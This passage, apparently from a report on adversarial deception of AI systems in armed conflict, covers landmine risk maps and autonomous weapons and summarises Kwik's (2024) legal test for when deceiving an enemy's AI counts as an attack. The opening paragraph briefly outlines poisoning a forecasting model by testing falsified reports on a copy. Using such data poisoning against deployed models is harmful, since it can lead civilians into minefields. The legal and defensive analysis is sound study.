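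That conclusion mostly concerns systems that recognise objects in images, but the argument about cost applies even more strongly to landmine maps. An armed group can suppress a report or lay mines somewhere else without computing a gradient. Organisations with limited money should therefore check incident reports and survey some low-risk areas before they pay for adversarial training. A well-resourced state, by contrast, could copy a violence forecasting model from public data, test falsified reports on the copy, and then coordinate many of them.

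### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict allows armies to deceive each other but also protects civilians from the consequences of an attack. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, asks when someone who deceives an enemy's AI system becomes the attacker. The answer determines who must check that a target is lawful, avoid excessive harm to civilians, and take all feasible precautions.

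Kwik's test is whether the deceiver can foresee violent consequences. He applies it to weapons that select their own targets:

| What the deception makes the weapon do | Does the deceiver count as an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Fire at things that are not there | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Become less accurate in general | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
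| Overlook a real target | Usually not |

Under the Oslo Manual, a set of rules drawn up by legal experts in 2020, someone who interferes with a weapon takes on an attacker's duties only if they intend it to strike indiscriminately. Kwik argues that foreseeing such a strike should be enough, because the weapon's owner often cannot detect the deception in time to protect civilians. He considers poisoning less likely to count as an attack, since the poisoner may not know when or where the enemy will use the system.

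A deceiver who does not count as an attacker must still distinguish between civilians and military targets, take constant care to spare civilians, and protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. They do not have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

Those who deploy the system still have their own duties even when the enemy has broken the law. They must monitor it, intervene if it starts to endanger civilians, and make it resistant to deception. Kwik limits the last duty to deception that they could foresee and identify. An army that carelessly trained a model on unverified data would find it harder to defend its conduct than one that had taken reasonable precautions and missed a sophisticated attack.

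Kwik assumes that the AI system is destructive, so applying his analysis to hazard-risk predictors requires some inference. The main difference is that a weapon that fails to detect a target does not fire, which usually makes civilians safer, while a landmine map that omits a minefield may lead civilians into it. If a group falsifies data so that people will use a mined road, the injuries are foreseeable, and the group appears responsible for them as an attacker under Kwik's test. The case for holding it responsible is much weaker if it falsifies data only to hide a military position and civilians are unlikely to go there.

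A group that lays mines where a model predicts little risk is engaging in strategic adaptation, not deceiving the model, so the rules on mines apply instead of this analysis. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, customary law also requires every party to a conflict, including armed groups, to take particular care to limit the indiscriminate effects of landmines, to record where it lays them as far as possible, and to remove them or help with their removal when the fighting ends. A group that then gave deminers false locations would be obstructing the removal it has to support.

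The duties attached to a predictor also depend on who deploys it. An army that uses a risk map to choose a route for evacuating civilians must take constant care, which plausibly includes checking whether an opponent has tampered with the data. A humanitarian organisation is not a party to the conflict, so these rules do not bind it in the same way. Its obligations come mainly from national law, its contracts and the international standards for mine action. Those standards require teams to inspect hazardous land thoroughly before they release it, so teams cannot declare a field safe on a low risk score alone.
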